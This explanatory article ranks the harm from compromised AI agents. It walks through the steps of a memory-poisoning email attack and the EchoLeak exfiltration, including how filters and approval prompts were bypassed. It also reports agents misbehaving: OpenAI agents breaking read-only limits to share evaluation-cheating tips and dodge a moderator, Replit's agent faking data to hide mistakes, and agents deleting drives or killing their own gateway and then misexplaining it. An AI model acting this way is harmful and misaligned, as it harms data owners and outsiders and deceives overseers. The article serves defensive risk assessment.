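# Ranking the Impact of Compromised AI Agents: From Destructive Actions to Influence over Human Decisions

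## What is being ranked: weaknesses, attacks and impacts

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to pursue a task by calling tools, which are functions for actions such as sending mail, running code or making a payment. An agent is compromised when an attacker gains control of some of what it does, says or remembers. The harm can range from a wasted hour of computing to an emptied database. Security teams often find more of these problems than they can fix at once, so they rank them. They use the ranking to decide what to repair first, how much to pay outside researchers for reporting a problem, and whether to release a product.

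The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security lists and methods, has a scoring system for AI agents called AIVSS. In its AIVSS document, OWASP acknowledges that industry, standards bodies and researchers share no definition of agentic AI. It uses a working definition: systems that set and pursue goals on their own, plan, draw on memory and act through external tools.

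*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that observes its surroundings, reasons about its objective, picks an action and feeds the result into its next decision. This loop is the important part for security. When a language model works alone, many failures end at the text it produces, unless a person or another program acts on that text. In an agent, hostile text can alter a decision, the decision can change a file or a stored memory, and the agent can later read that file or memory and act on it.

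### One hostile email

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text to the agent. In indirect injection, the attacker supplies material that the agent reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, document or email. Both work because a model receives its instructions and the material it reads as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart.

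In April 2025, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find their flaws, published a worked example of an attack in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*. Bryan, Severi and colleagues built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o model and let it decide when to read from and write to a long-term memory.

1. The attacker sends a polite message asking about gaps in some technical documentation. In the middle is a request to remember that, for all future emails about the company's code, the recipient should quietly forward each reply to an outside address.
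2. The assistant processes the message as part of its routine work.
3. The assistant judges the request worth keeping and writes it to memory. Nothing checks where the request came from or whether it makes sense.
4. Later, somebody sends a genuine question about the code. The assistant searches its memory for context and retrieves the planted instruction.
5. The assistant answers the question properly. Then it calls its mail tool again and forwards the thread to the attacker.

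Bryan and colleagues tested the assistant on 30 emails, ten of which concerned internal code and called for a reply. The attack succeeded on four of those ten and failed on the other six because the assistant didn't check its memory before answering. The team then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, so that the assistant searched its memory before every reply, and the success rate rose above 80%. The assistant still handled unrelated mail correctly, so its owner would have noticed little wrong. With an earlier, cruder version of the planted instruction, the assistant often mentioned the forwarding in its reply, which made the theft easy to spot.

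These percentages come from ten emails and a model that is now old, so they are weak evidence about any current product. But the method has continued to work on newer systems. Chhabra and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant from mid-2025 that allowed a "zero-click" attack, in which an email could make the assistant send out sensitive data with no action by the user. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which draws on a further year of attacks on working agents, reports that indirect injection was still the most reliable way in and that testers often combined it with poisoned memory.

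### Route, weakness, impact and likelihood

A bug report on this attack would probably be titled "prompt injection" or "memory poisoning". A reader would learn almost nothing about the attack's severity from the title alone, because both terms describe how the attacker got in rather than what the attacker gained.

The email is the route in, though a shared document or a web page might have served as well. The weaknesses are in the assistant, which cannot separate instructions from data, stores what it reads without validation, and has a mail tool that accepts any recipient. The impact is that an outsider reads the company's correspondence about its code. The likelihood that all this happens depends on how many attackers try and how often they succeed.

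The experiment shows why likelihood needs to be kept separate from impact. A small change to the system prompt doubled the success rate, but each successful theft did as much harm as before. Severity, meaning how bad the harm is if somebody exploits the weakness, therefore stayed the same, while risk, which combines severity with likelihood, went up. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, also has analysts assess the likelihood and impact of each threat separately before they set priorities. Many published severity scales, however, count ease of exploitation as part of severity, so two teams can both report a "high severity" finding and mean different things by it.

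Frequency can similarly be confused with harm. In the 2026 update, Microsoft reports that the failure its testers exploited most consistently was bypassing the step at which a human approves an action. That is valuable evidence about likelihood, but the failure is not necessarily the most harmful, because the harm depends on what the approval step was guarding. For example, an attacker gains very little by bypassing approval for a calendar entry.

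*A Taxonomy for Agentic Failure* separates causes from consequences with a customer-service example. A user exploits weak identity checks to request a large refund, and the agent uses its legitimate access to pay it. The cause is Identity & Privilege Abuse, an entry in OWASP's list of agent risks. The event is external fraud, and the impact is lost money and disputes with customers. If the same weak checks had guarded a list of shop opening hours, the cause would have been the same but there would have been almost no impact.

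### What the attacker achieves

Computer security has long described harm in terms of three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read information. Integrity means that data and systems stay as their owners set them. Availability means that a system works when needed. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) defines a security failure as the loss of one of these properties. It distinguishes this from a safety failure, which typically harms users or society at large, for instance when a system gives some users worse service than others.

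The hostile email damages integrity first, when the false instruction enters the assistant's memory, and then confidentiality, when the mail goes out. As an example of lost availability, Bryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who tells an agent to reject all future requests, so that it refuses the next person who uses it.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are too broad for ranking impacts, because a leaked lunch menu and a leaked administrator password are both failures of confidentiality. Seven impact categories, each defined by what the attacker achieves, divide impacts more finely.

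| Impact category | What the attacker achieves | Property mainly lost |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | The agent deletes or corrupts data, or breaks a system it can reach | Integrity, availability |
| Data theft | The agent passes private information to someone with no right to it | Confidentiality |
| Credential theft | The agent gives up passwords, keys or tokens that open other systems | Confidentiality, then possibly all three |
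| Impersonation | The attacker acts under the name of a person or of another agent | Integrity |
| Resource abuse | The agent burns computing time, money or usage quotas | Availability |
| Damage to the agent itself | The agent corrupts or disables its own memory, settings or service | Integrity, availability |
| Manipulation | A person who relies on the agent makes the decision the attacker wants | None fits well |

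Some lists use "self-harm" to mean damage to the agent itself, such as when an agent wipes its own settings. This can be confusing because elsewhere in AI safety, including in chatbot filters, the term refers to users hurting themselves.

The categories overlap in practice. The email assistant suffered damage to its memory and then stole data, and a stolen key may lead to anything else in the table. Manipulation fits the three properties worst, because every file can stay secret, intact and available while a manager approves a bad payment on an agent's advice. Bryan and colleagues include such cases under an effect they call incorrect decision-making, which covers decisions by users as well as by the system.

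### How published lists sort attacks

Few published lists use categories like these. Baek and colleagues reviewed 66 agent security studies from 2022 to 2026 and found that existing classifications mostly organise threats along a single dimension, which differs from one list to the next.

OWASP's best-known list for agents goes mainly by attack technique. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced it in December 2025, and OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies with contributing. The ten entries are:

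- Agent Goal Hijack
- Tool Misuse
- Identity & Privilege Abuse
- Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities
- Unexpected Code Execution
- Memory & Context Poisoning
- Insecure Inter-Agent Communication
- Cascading Failures
- Human-Agent Trust Exploitation
- Rogue Agents

Sotiropoulos and colleagues attach a known incident to most of the entries and file EchoLeak under Agent Goal Hijack. The entries include both attacker actions, such as memory poisoning, and ways for harm to spread whoever started it, such as cascading failures. OWASP's AIVSS document says the entries emphasise attacker techniques and failure modes, and treats a rogue agent as a condition that emerges when several other controls have failed.

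Huang's framework, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and applications. This helps engineers identify which part of a system to repair, but it doesn't give a direct way to compare harms, because the same impact can appear under several layers. Huang lists denial of service, an attack that makes a system unavailable, separately under data operations, agent frameworks, infrastructure and evaluation. Some attacks also cross layers. In one of Huang's examples, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and from there poisons the agent's data store, which corrupts the next update of the underlying model.

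The layers have since changed. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the industry body released for open review in June, has ten layers in three domains. It follows the architecture in Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026), which places infrastructure in Layers 1 to 3, while Huang's original placed it in Layer 4. Readers therefore need the version number to interpret an old finding labelled "Layer 4".

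*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) classifies threats by where they come from. Endogenous threats stem from flaws inside the agent, exogenous threats come from an outside adversary, and interaction threats arise as the agent deals with tools, other agents and its environment. Indirect prompt injection counts as exogenous, whatever it makes the agent do.

Ma, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ASEval*, a system for testing agents automatically, start from the form the failure takes. They use three classes, which they refine into 20 subcategories:

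- A boundary breach gets the agent past a limit on its behaviour, for example by escaping the sandbox, the closed-off area in which it is supposed to work.
- Persistent-state corruption changes something the agent carries into later sessions, such as its memory, its configuration files or its installed add-ons.
- A harmful operation does damage directly through the agent's tools. Ma and colleagues place information leakage, data exfiltration, dangerous commands and resource exhaustion here.

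This third class comes close to a list of impacts, but the other two describe a hold the attacker has gained and may not have used yet. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) instead sort by observable behaviour into seven domains, including privacy, tool misuse and access control.

Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy comes closest to sorting failures by effect, though that is not its main principle. Bryan and colleagues classify 27 failure modes by whether they concern safety or security and whether they are new with agents or already known from other AI systems. They separately list eight effects: agent misalignment, agent action abuse, agent denial of service, incorrect decision-making, user trust erosion, impact outside the intended environment, user harm and knowledge loss. For each new failure mode, they note which effects it could have. All six new security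 failures, from a compromised agent to a malicious agent that an attacker slips into a group, have the same six possible effects, so knowing which one occurred gives almost no help in predicting the harm. Bryan and colleagues also write that the effects depend on the system's context and architecture.

The 2026 update added seven failure modes. One of them, goal hijacking, was previously part of agent compromise. Microsoft separated the two because an attacker can redirect an agent's goal without fully taking over the agent. The distinction is useful to testers, but it also means that the number of failure modes can grow when analysts split an existing category, even if no new harm has appeared.

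### The same email under four schemes

The hostile email shows how much these principles differ. Bryan and colleagues present their case as memory poisoning. The other placements below follow from each scheme's published definitions.

| Scheme | Sorts mainly by | Where the email belongs |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's Agentic Top 10 | Attack technique | Memory & Context Poisoning; Agent Goal Hijack also fits |
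| MAESTRO (2025) | System layer | Data operations, for the planted memory; agent ecosystem, for the misused mail tool |
| ASEval | Form of failure | Persistent-state corruption, then harmful operation |
| Microsoft's list of effects (2025) | Effect | Agent action abuse |

In Bryan and colleagues' definition of agent action abuse, the agent keeps its original purpose and also serves the attacker's. This is the right effect here because the assistant continued to answer its mail.

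Adding up the labels in the table would count a single email seven times. Converting one list into another before counting does not solve the problem, even when both come from the same organisation. In its AIVSS document, OWASP maps the Agentic Top 10 onto the document's own ten core risks but states that the match is not strictly one-to-one. The ten entries have only eight core risks as their primary matches. Tool Misuse and Unexpected Code Execution share one, and so do Identity & Privilege Abuse and Rogue Agents. The other two core risks, untraceability and insecure interaction with critical systems, appear only as secondary matches. Chhabra and colleagues also warn that the categories in their own survey are not mutually exclusive.

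Ranks are even harder to combine than counts. A high rank for memory poisoning on a list of techniques is relative only to other techniques, and a layer number in MAESTRO indicates position in a stack, not importance.

If the planted instruction had told the assistant to delete every thread about the code, and the assistant had a tool for doing so, the company would face destruction instead of theft. Yet the email would stay in the same category in OWASP's list, in MAESTRO and among Microsoft's effects. In ASEval it would still be a harmful operation, and only the subcategory would change. If the attacker instead planted the forwarding instruction in a third-party add-on, the technique would become a supply-chain attack, but the company would lose the same correspondence. A team that ranks by any of these labels will therefore rank unequal harms as equal, and will sometimes give the same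 harm a different rank because the attack was delivered differently.

Baek and colleagues propose describing each threat along four dimensions: the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses to enter, the security property it violates, and the type of agent architecture in which researchers have tested it. They allow several labels on each dimension. This removes the forced choice between dimensions in the table above, but the labels still omit the size of the harm. For example, leaking a lunch menu and leaking a password both violate confidentiality.

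### What a finding must record

How much harm a weakness can do depends on the particular system, so the ranking should be of findings. A finding is one reported weakness in one system, together with the harm it allows. Prompt injection in general has no severity, and a finding can be given one only once its record covers six points.

| Point | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Agent | Email assistant on GPT-4o with long-term memory, handling incoming mail by itself |
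| Permissions | Can read incoming mail, write to and search its memory, and send mail outside the company |
| Attacker | Anyone who can deliver one email; the sample message carried an address at the recipient's own company |
| Action achieved | Forwarded threads about internal code to an outsider, in 4 of 10 tries and later in more than 80% |
| Victim | The company that owns the code, and the people who wrote to it |
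| Existing safeguards | No validation of what enters memory, and no human approval of the forwarding |

An agent's permissions often determine the impact of an attack. If the mail tool had accepted only addresses inside the company, the injection would have succeeded just as often, but the outsider would have received nothing.

The entry for the attacker needs more care than it usually gets. The sample message appeared to come from a colleague, but the test does not show whether the attack needs a colleague's account or a convincing forgery, or whether a message from any stranger would work. If it needs the account or the forgery, fewer people can carry it out.

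"Action achieved" covers what the agent did, not what it said it would do or what a tester thinks it might have done next. Ma and colleagues apply this rule in ASEval, where they count a risk as triggered only after examining the complete trace of a session, including the agent's tool calls and the environment's responses, because an agent's final message can look harmless when its actions were not.

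Safeguards need testing before anyone gives them credit. Bryan and colleagues describe an agent that must ask permission before it sends mail, but whose request mentions neither the recipient nor the content. The user approves, and a sensitive document goes to people who should not see it. Microsoft's testers also got past approval steps by wearing users down with requests.

Published templates do not require all six points. The AIVSS template requires a category, a score for the underlying software weakness, and ratings of ten agent capabilities, such as autonomy and persistent memory. A written description of the finding is optional and there is no separate field for the victim, so an assessor can file a valid record that gives a severity score without saying who was harmed or how.

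## Rating destruction, resource abuse and damage to the agent itself

Destruction, resource abuse and damage to the agent itself are the easiest of the seven impact categories to rate, because the victim loses something with a definite earlier state, such as files, money or a working service. The rating depends mostly on how much the victim can recover and how soon.

Several well-documented cases in these categories had no attacker. They show how much harm an agent can do with ordinary permissions, but not how easily an attacker could cause the same harm. An attacker who hijacked the same agent would have those permissions and could also choose the target.

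### Destruction

An agent rarely has to break in anywhere to destroy data or disable a system. Its valid permissions are enough to turn an ordinary command into data loss:

1. The owner gives the agent a command line so that it can build and test software. The account behind that command line can delete anything the owner can delete.
2. The task calls for a routine deletion, such as clearing temporary files.
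3. The agent writes a delete command with the wrong target, either by mistake or because an attacker's text supplied the target.
4. If the tool asks for approval, a person has a chance to spot the wrong folder name. Otherwise the command goes straight to the operating system.
5. The operating system checks only whether the account has permission. It does, and the files disappear.

The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes how an AI agent, with no attacker involved, wiped the D: drive of a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, identified as Tassos M. He isn't a developer, and he was using Antigravity, Google's tool in which an AI agent writes and runs software, to build a program that would sort his photographs into folders by rating. He had switched on "Turbo mode", which lets the agent run commands without asking. When the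 agent tried to clear the project's cache of temporary files, its command targeted the root of the drive instead of the project folder and deleted everything on it.

The agent wrongly blamed the permanent loss on the command's "quiet" flag, saying in an account quoted by Fudzilla that the flag had bypassed the Recycle Bin. On Windows, the flag only suppresses a request for confirmation. Folders deleted from the command line skip the Recycle Bin with or without it, so fixing the flag would not prevent another permanent loss. Assessors should reconstruct events from the logs and verify the agent's explanation before relying on it.

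Tassos ran a recovery program, but it could not restore his images or videos. Although the agent had emptied a whole drive, he permanently lost only a small part of its contents because he had copies of most of the files on another drive.

How often an attacker could provoke such a command depends heavily on the model. Ma and colleagues tested agents on eleven models, and their category of dangerous commands includes deleting files and killing system processes. Standard injection techniques almost never worked on agents running GPT-5.4 or GLM-5.1. They worked in 37.5% of cases on Qwen3.5-35B, a smaller open model, counting any case where at least one of three runs triggered the harm. Ma and colleagues also warn that an agent can cause this damage without any hostile text, by reading a vague request to clean up the workspace as permission to delete. These results help estimate how likely destructive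 commands are, but not how severe their effects would be.

Four facts do most to set the severity of destruction.

| Fact | Lowers the rating | Raises the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | One project folder | A shared database, or every drive the account can reach |
| Backups | A recent copy that the agent cannot touch | No copy, or only copies that the agent can also delete |
| Recovery time | Minutes, with a rollback | Days of rebuilding while customers wait |
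| Physical effects | None | Damaged equipment or injured people |

To rate the destruction of data, an assessor needs to know how old the latest backup is and how long it takes to restore, not just whether backups exist. Suppose a shop copies its order database every midnight, an agent deletes the database at six in the evening, and restoring it takes four hours. The shop permanently loses 18 hours of orders and cannot trade during the restore. Hourly copies would cut the permanent loss to at most an hour of orders, but the shop would still be closed for four hours.

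The agent's access to the backups matters as much as the backup schedule. An accidental deletion may well miss the backups, as it did in the Antigravity case, but an attacker would look for them and delete them first. If the agent's account can write to the backup store, the assessor should rate the finding as though no backup existed.

Physical effects need to be rated separately because backups cannot reverse them. One of OWASP's AIVSS examples is set at a water plant. If a compromised agent contaminated the water there, restoring the control software would not clean the water or heal anyone who drank it.

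### Resource abuse

Resource abuse is when an agent uses up computing time, money, quotas or other people's capacity for no purpose its owner wants. The simplest form is a tool loop, in which the agent keeps calling a tool that returns an error or a message to try again.

Loops get more expensive with each round. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the surrounding software resends the conversation each time, including failed attempts. If every round adds the same amount of text, doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the text processed, though providers often discount the repeated part. The loop ends when the model tries something different, a quota runs out, the software enforces a limit, or a person notices and stops it. Ma and colleagues limited the agent to 600 seconds per turn in their tests.

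A large bill alone is weak evidence of abuse. The same tests used more than 20 billion tokens, the small units of text by which providers usually charge, for legitimate research. An assessor has to compare the spending with what the task needed.

A spending cap makes the worst case easy to calculate. Suppose a looping agent makes 20 calls a minute at 5 cents each, which comes to $1 a minute. The loop starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and somebody notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. Without a cap the bill is $3,780. With a hard cap of $200, the loop stops after 3 hours and 20 minutes. Billing systems often count spending with a delay, and a delay of 15 minutes would let another $15 through. If r is the rate of spending, t the time until somebody notices, C the cap and d the billing delay, then:

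loss ≤ the smaller of r × t and C + r × d

Here that is the smaller of $3,780 and $215, so the owner loses at most $215.

How well a cap limits the loss depends heavily on how it is set up. An alert at $200 doesn't cap spending if nobody reads it until Monday. A $200 cap that resets every midnight would allow about $800 over the same weekend, because the loop runs on four calendar days. A $200 cap on each of 50 agents allows $10,000 in total. A cap also stops the agent when the money runs out, so an attacker who wants the agent offline only has to spend its allowance.

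The loss from stolen computing time can be calculated similarly. An attacker who can run code through an agent can use the owner's machines for other work, such as mining cryptocurrency. The loss on rented machines is the rental price, which a spending cap limits, while the loss on machines the owner already has is slower jobs and higher electricity use. However, the attacker's access is often worth more than the computing time, because someone who can run a mining program can usually read files too. In that case, the finding should be rated by the data the attacker can reach.

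### Load on outsiders

A cap protects only the person who pays for the agent. In 2026, OpenAI's agents imposed large costs on people who had no contract with the company and no control over the agents.

The best-known case involves DseWiki, a German-language programming wiki run by volunteers. According to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, the site was 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's agents used it as a message board to share tips for cheating on the company's evaluation tasks. Independent researchers counted more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. The agents were supposed to have read-only internet access, but Business Today (2026) reports that they found a flaw in the site that let them post. OpenAI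 described the episode as misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions, and none of these accounts mentions an outside attacker.

Business Today gives a timeline of the moderator's work:

- On June 2 the moderator first noticed spam posts. By June 16 there were thousands of edits a week.
- On June 19 the agents began naming backup pages with "ZZZ", having noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order.
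- In the days that followed, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400.
- On June 22 the edits stopped. The clean-up took another five weeks.

At those rates, each day of posting left about three more days of deletion. The moderator spent tens of hours deleting posts in total. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, notes that nobody outside OpenAI connected the activity to the company until researchers went looking for unauthorised AI behaviour in late August. The deletions don't seem to have ended the activity. Nolan reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down.

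Measured by OpenAI's computing bill, the harm was negligible, but the moderator spent weeks of unpaid evenings dealing with it. The rating is lower because nobody lost a large sum and the site was nearly dormant, but higher because the victim could not stop the activity at its source and the agents worked around the clean-up. Counts and dates vary between reports. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) gives 15,000 to 18,000 edits over three months, and the rating would be the same at either end of that range.

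Load on a busier service affects more people. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, disclosed that OpenAI's agents had visited millions of its pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that Wikimedia linked this traffic to a partial outage of its Wikidata Query Service, which researchers and programmers use to search a public database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that half of outside queries timed out during the outage and that six servers answered from data more than 20 hours old.

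Wikimedia's engineering ticket, *Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (2026), explains why the damage spread beyond slow queries. The service searches a copy of the database, which a separate program keeps current. When the load rose on May 7, an automatic limit on requests blocked the updating program as well as other users. The copy became outdated, which triggered another protection that slowed requests to Wikidata itself. Engineers limited the heaviest users on May 8, but they had based their rules on a sample of one request in 128, which did not include one scraper, an automated program that collects data in bulk. They identified it in the full logs on May 11, and timeouts returned to normal.

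The size of the outage is well documented, but its cause is less certain. The ticket mentions only scrapers, not OpenAI, and even in October Wikimedia described the link only as possible. A team can therefore use the case to judge how severe such an overload is, but should be careful about treating it as proof that agents caused one.

Overload can also expose data by accident. Fortune (2026) reports that agents requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. The requests contained one user's access key and the agents' queries for crime statistics, and the university's public statistics page displayed them.

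Bounty programmes tend to pay little for denial of service, which seems fair when a replaceable service slows down briefly. The rating should go up if the overload lasts for days, other systems also use the overloaded one, or the people affected cannot block the traffic themselves.

### Damage to the agent itself

A compromised agent can also corrupt its own memory, overwrite its settings, switch off its safeguards or stop working. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated lasting damage and loss of service on OpenClaw, an open-source agent with long-term memory and access to its host computer.

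In the memory test, the attacker used a prompt injection to add an invented rule to the agent's memory file, requiring it to refuse any request that mentioned the programming language C++. In a later session, with the attacker gone, a user asked for a simple C++ program and the agent refused. This was one demonstration without a success rate, so it shows only that the damage can outlast the session in which it began.

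The loss of service happened without an attacker. A user told the agent that a suspicious address had been detected and asked it to remove the risk completely, with no need for confirmation. The agent then took these steps:

1. It looked through the network connections, picked out two suspicious addresses and found weak settings in its own gateway, the program that connects it to its users.
2. It tried to block the addresses, but the firewall tool was not installed.
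3. It tried to tighten the gateway's settings, but the file lay outside the folder it was allowed to change.
4. It tried to restart the service in the usual way, but the system could not find the service.
5. It killed the running gateway and tried to start it again by hand. The gateway went down and the agent could not bring it back.

Each step was a plausible response to the request, and the safeguard that stopped step 3 worked, but nothing prevented the agent from killing the program it needed to finish its own repair. Recovery then depended on somebody with another way into the machine. Whether a separate program can restart the agent automatically affects the rating, because the outage may last seconds if one can, but on an unattended machine without one it may last until somebody gets there.

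Resource abuse can also cause loss of service. In another of Deng and colleagues' tests, an attacker had the agent run a script that drove the processor from near idle to full load and cut off the gateway. Such an event fits both categories, and a team should record both impacts under a single finding.

The severity of stopping an agent depends on the work it was doing. If an agent that summarises meetings fails for an afternoon, people can use their own notes. If an agent that screens payments for fraud fails, payments may wait in a queue, which delays customers, or go through unscreened, which may lose the company money it never recovers. An attacker may have stopped the agent to get fraudulent payments through. A finding should therefore record what relies on the agent, whether people can take over its work, and whether the processes that rely on it pause or continue unchecked.

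Most plain crashes have a simple remedy, which is to restart the agent. Restarting does much less for the other kinds of damage.

| Damage | After a restart | What repair takes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of service | The agent usually works again | A restart from outside the agent |
| Corrupted memory | The false entry loads again | Finding the entry or restoring an earlier copy, then reviewing work done since |
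| Overwritten settings | The altered settings load again | Restoring settings from a trusted copy |
| Disabled safeguard | The safeguard stays off | Turning it on again, then checking what passed in the meantime |

Lasting corruption is usually worse than a crash because people can rely on the agent without knowing that anything is wrong. A crash has an obvious start, and the agent does no further harm while it is down. Suppose a false rule enters the memory of an agent that handles 200 customer requests a day, and somebody notices after ten days. The company may have to review 2,000 answers as well as repair the memory. If it keeps memory copies for only a week, every copy will contain the false rule. Deng and colleagues propose checking entries before the agent stores them, and restoring a trusted checkpoint if its behaviour drifts. Restoring a checkpoint works only if the owner keeps checkpoints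 for longer than the corruption is likely to go unnoticed.

However, a crash while the agent is controlling equipment can do more harm than a false memory entry about a user's preferred font. The C++ rule was fairly easy to notice because it made the agent refuse openly. A rule that slightly changed the agent's recommendations would probably go unnoticed for much longer.

Disabling a safeguard is hard to rate because it may cause no harm at first. Deng and colleagues point out that OpenClaw lets users turn off the sandbox and the check that a plugin comes from its stated author. If an attacker makes the agent change those settings, everything may run normally until the next malicious plugin arrives. The rating should reflect what the safeguard was blocking, and it should be higher if nobody would get a warning that the safeguard is off.

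Stronger models reduce these risks but don't remove them. Ma and colleagues found that memory tampering and malicious add-ons remained dangerous even for the best models they tested. Under attacks designed for agents, GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall rate of triggered risks, 15.2%, but its rate for malicious add-ons was 33%. GPT-5.4 is no longer OpenAI's leading model, so the exact figures are dated, but they still suggest that a low average can hide a weakness in the part of the agent that carries damage from one session to the next.

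### Dramatic actions and recoverable losses

The rating of an agent's action should take into account what the victim can restore. A common mistake is to consider only how alarming the action sounds. According to The Register, an agent from the coding tool Replit deleted a customer's live database in 2025. The platform indicated that it could not restore the data, but the customer recovered the database with a rollback, so the deletion by itself deserved a lower rating than it might seem to. The agent had also produced fake data to hide its mistakes. A rollback cannot correct decisions that people made based on that data, so the fake data could have done more lasting harm than the deletion.

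Labels from victims and agents have the same problem. *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that Antigravity wiped a user's C: drive on July 21, 2026. The user rated the incident "P1 - Critical" and called the loss total and irreversible. Nobody has confirmed the report, but the rating could well be right, since losing the drive that holds the operating system stops all work on the computer. An assessor would need to know which files had copies elsewhere and how long the user took to get the machine working again to check the rating. The deletion of Tassos's drive was also irreversible, but most of his files survived. The agent in that case wrote that it was "horrified" and called the deletion a "critical failure", but this is generated text, not a measurement of the damage.

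Raters tend to score small changes too low. One line added to an agent's memory file may deserve a higher rating than a wiped drive if the owner can restore the drive within hours but the line has been distorting the agent's work for a month.

The most reliable evidence about recovery is a restore that somebody has carried out and timed. Replit's claim about recovery was wrong, and untested claims can err in either direction. Until the owner has tested a restore, the team should record recovery as unknown and rate the finding as if the restore would fail.

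## Rating data theft, credential theft and impersonation

Ratings for data theft, credential theft and impersonation depend less on recovery than on what the attacker can do with the information or authority, and for how long. Restoring a backup can recover a deleted database but can't make an attacker give up copied data. Nothing goes missing when an attacker copies files or passwords or impersonates someone, so the victim may not notice for weeks.

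### Data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal private data through an agent:

1. The agent can read private data, such as a mailbox or customer records.
2. The agent also reads text that an attacker could have written, such as incoming mail or a web page.
3. The agent has a channel for sending information out. Email will do, and so will a web request or an image that loads from an outside address.

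Each of these is an ordinary feature, and a single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It let an agent read public bug reports that anyone can file, read the owner's private code, and propose changes that could leak that code.

Removing any one condition prevents the theft. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a model on an isolated network cannot send data out by itself, even if somebody has trained malicious behaviour into it. Willison lists 14 cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Grok. He reports that vendors fixed almost all such flaws promptly, usually by removing the third condition, a channel for sending data out.

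This kind of fix doesn't make the model less likely to follow planted text. A finding that a vendor has closed can therefore come back when the owner connects a new tool, so an assessor should recheck the three conditions each time that happens.

### EchoLeak and its two scores

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all three conditions. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attacker who had no account at the victim's company and could not query its Copilot, but could send an employee an email. The attack went as follows:

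1. The attacker sends an email that resembles ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. The instructions lead Copilot to put an image in its answer, with sensitive details from the documents in the image's address.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically, and the request carries the details to the attacker.

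The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, a second filter that removed outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which images could load. It was zero-click, but it still depended on the employee using Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which Microsoft fixed in July 2024, that required the victim to click a link. Removing the click makes an attack more likely to succeed but no more severe.

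Researchers at Aim Labs found EchoLeak and reported it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Any severity rating for EchoLeak therefore describes what an attacker could have done.

GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, lists two ratings for it on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave it 9.3 ("Critical"), while the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 7.5 ("High"). Both judged that the attack was easy, worked over a network, needed no privileges or user action, and caused a high loss of confidentiality. The scores differ only because Microsoft also judged that the harm reached beyond the flawed component and that the attacker could tamper with some data, while the NVD disagreed on both points.

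Neither score depends on whose Copilot the attacker reached. The attacker could steal at most what that employee could read, but an attack on a trainee would have scored the same 9.3 as one on the finance director. A company that ranks its own findings has to account for the employee's access itself.

### Sensitivity, numbers and permanence

The severity of a data theft depends mainly on how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns, and whether it can be changed afterwards. Teams often overlook the last factor, although it determines how much harm the theft can still do after the victim discovers it.

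| Stolen data | Can the victim change it? | Harm that remains after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes, in minutes | Little, unless the owner used it elsewhere too |
| Payment card number | Yes, in days | Fraud until the bank blocks the card |
| Unpublished company results | No, but they stop being secret on a known date | Unfair trading until that date |
| Home address | Only by moving | Years of risk, and physical danger for some people |
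| Medical history | No | Blackmail or discrimination at any later time |

A finding that exposes the psychiatric records of 300 patients should normally rank higher than one that exposes 40,000 passwords for a recipe site, even though it affects far fewer people. The site can force everyone to choose a new password the same evening, but the clinic cannot make the records private again. The number of people is most useful for comparing thefts of the same kind of data, such as 300 psychiatric records and 3,000.

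Assessors should count all the data the agent could have sent, not just the sample a tester extracted. An attacker would keep extracting data after the first customer's record, where a tester will usually stop because the point has been proved.

### Credential theft

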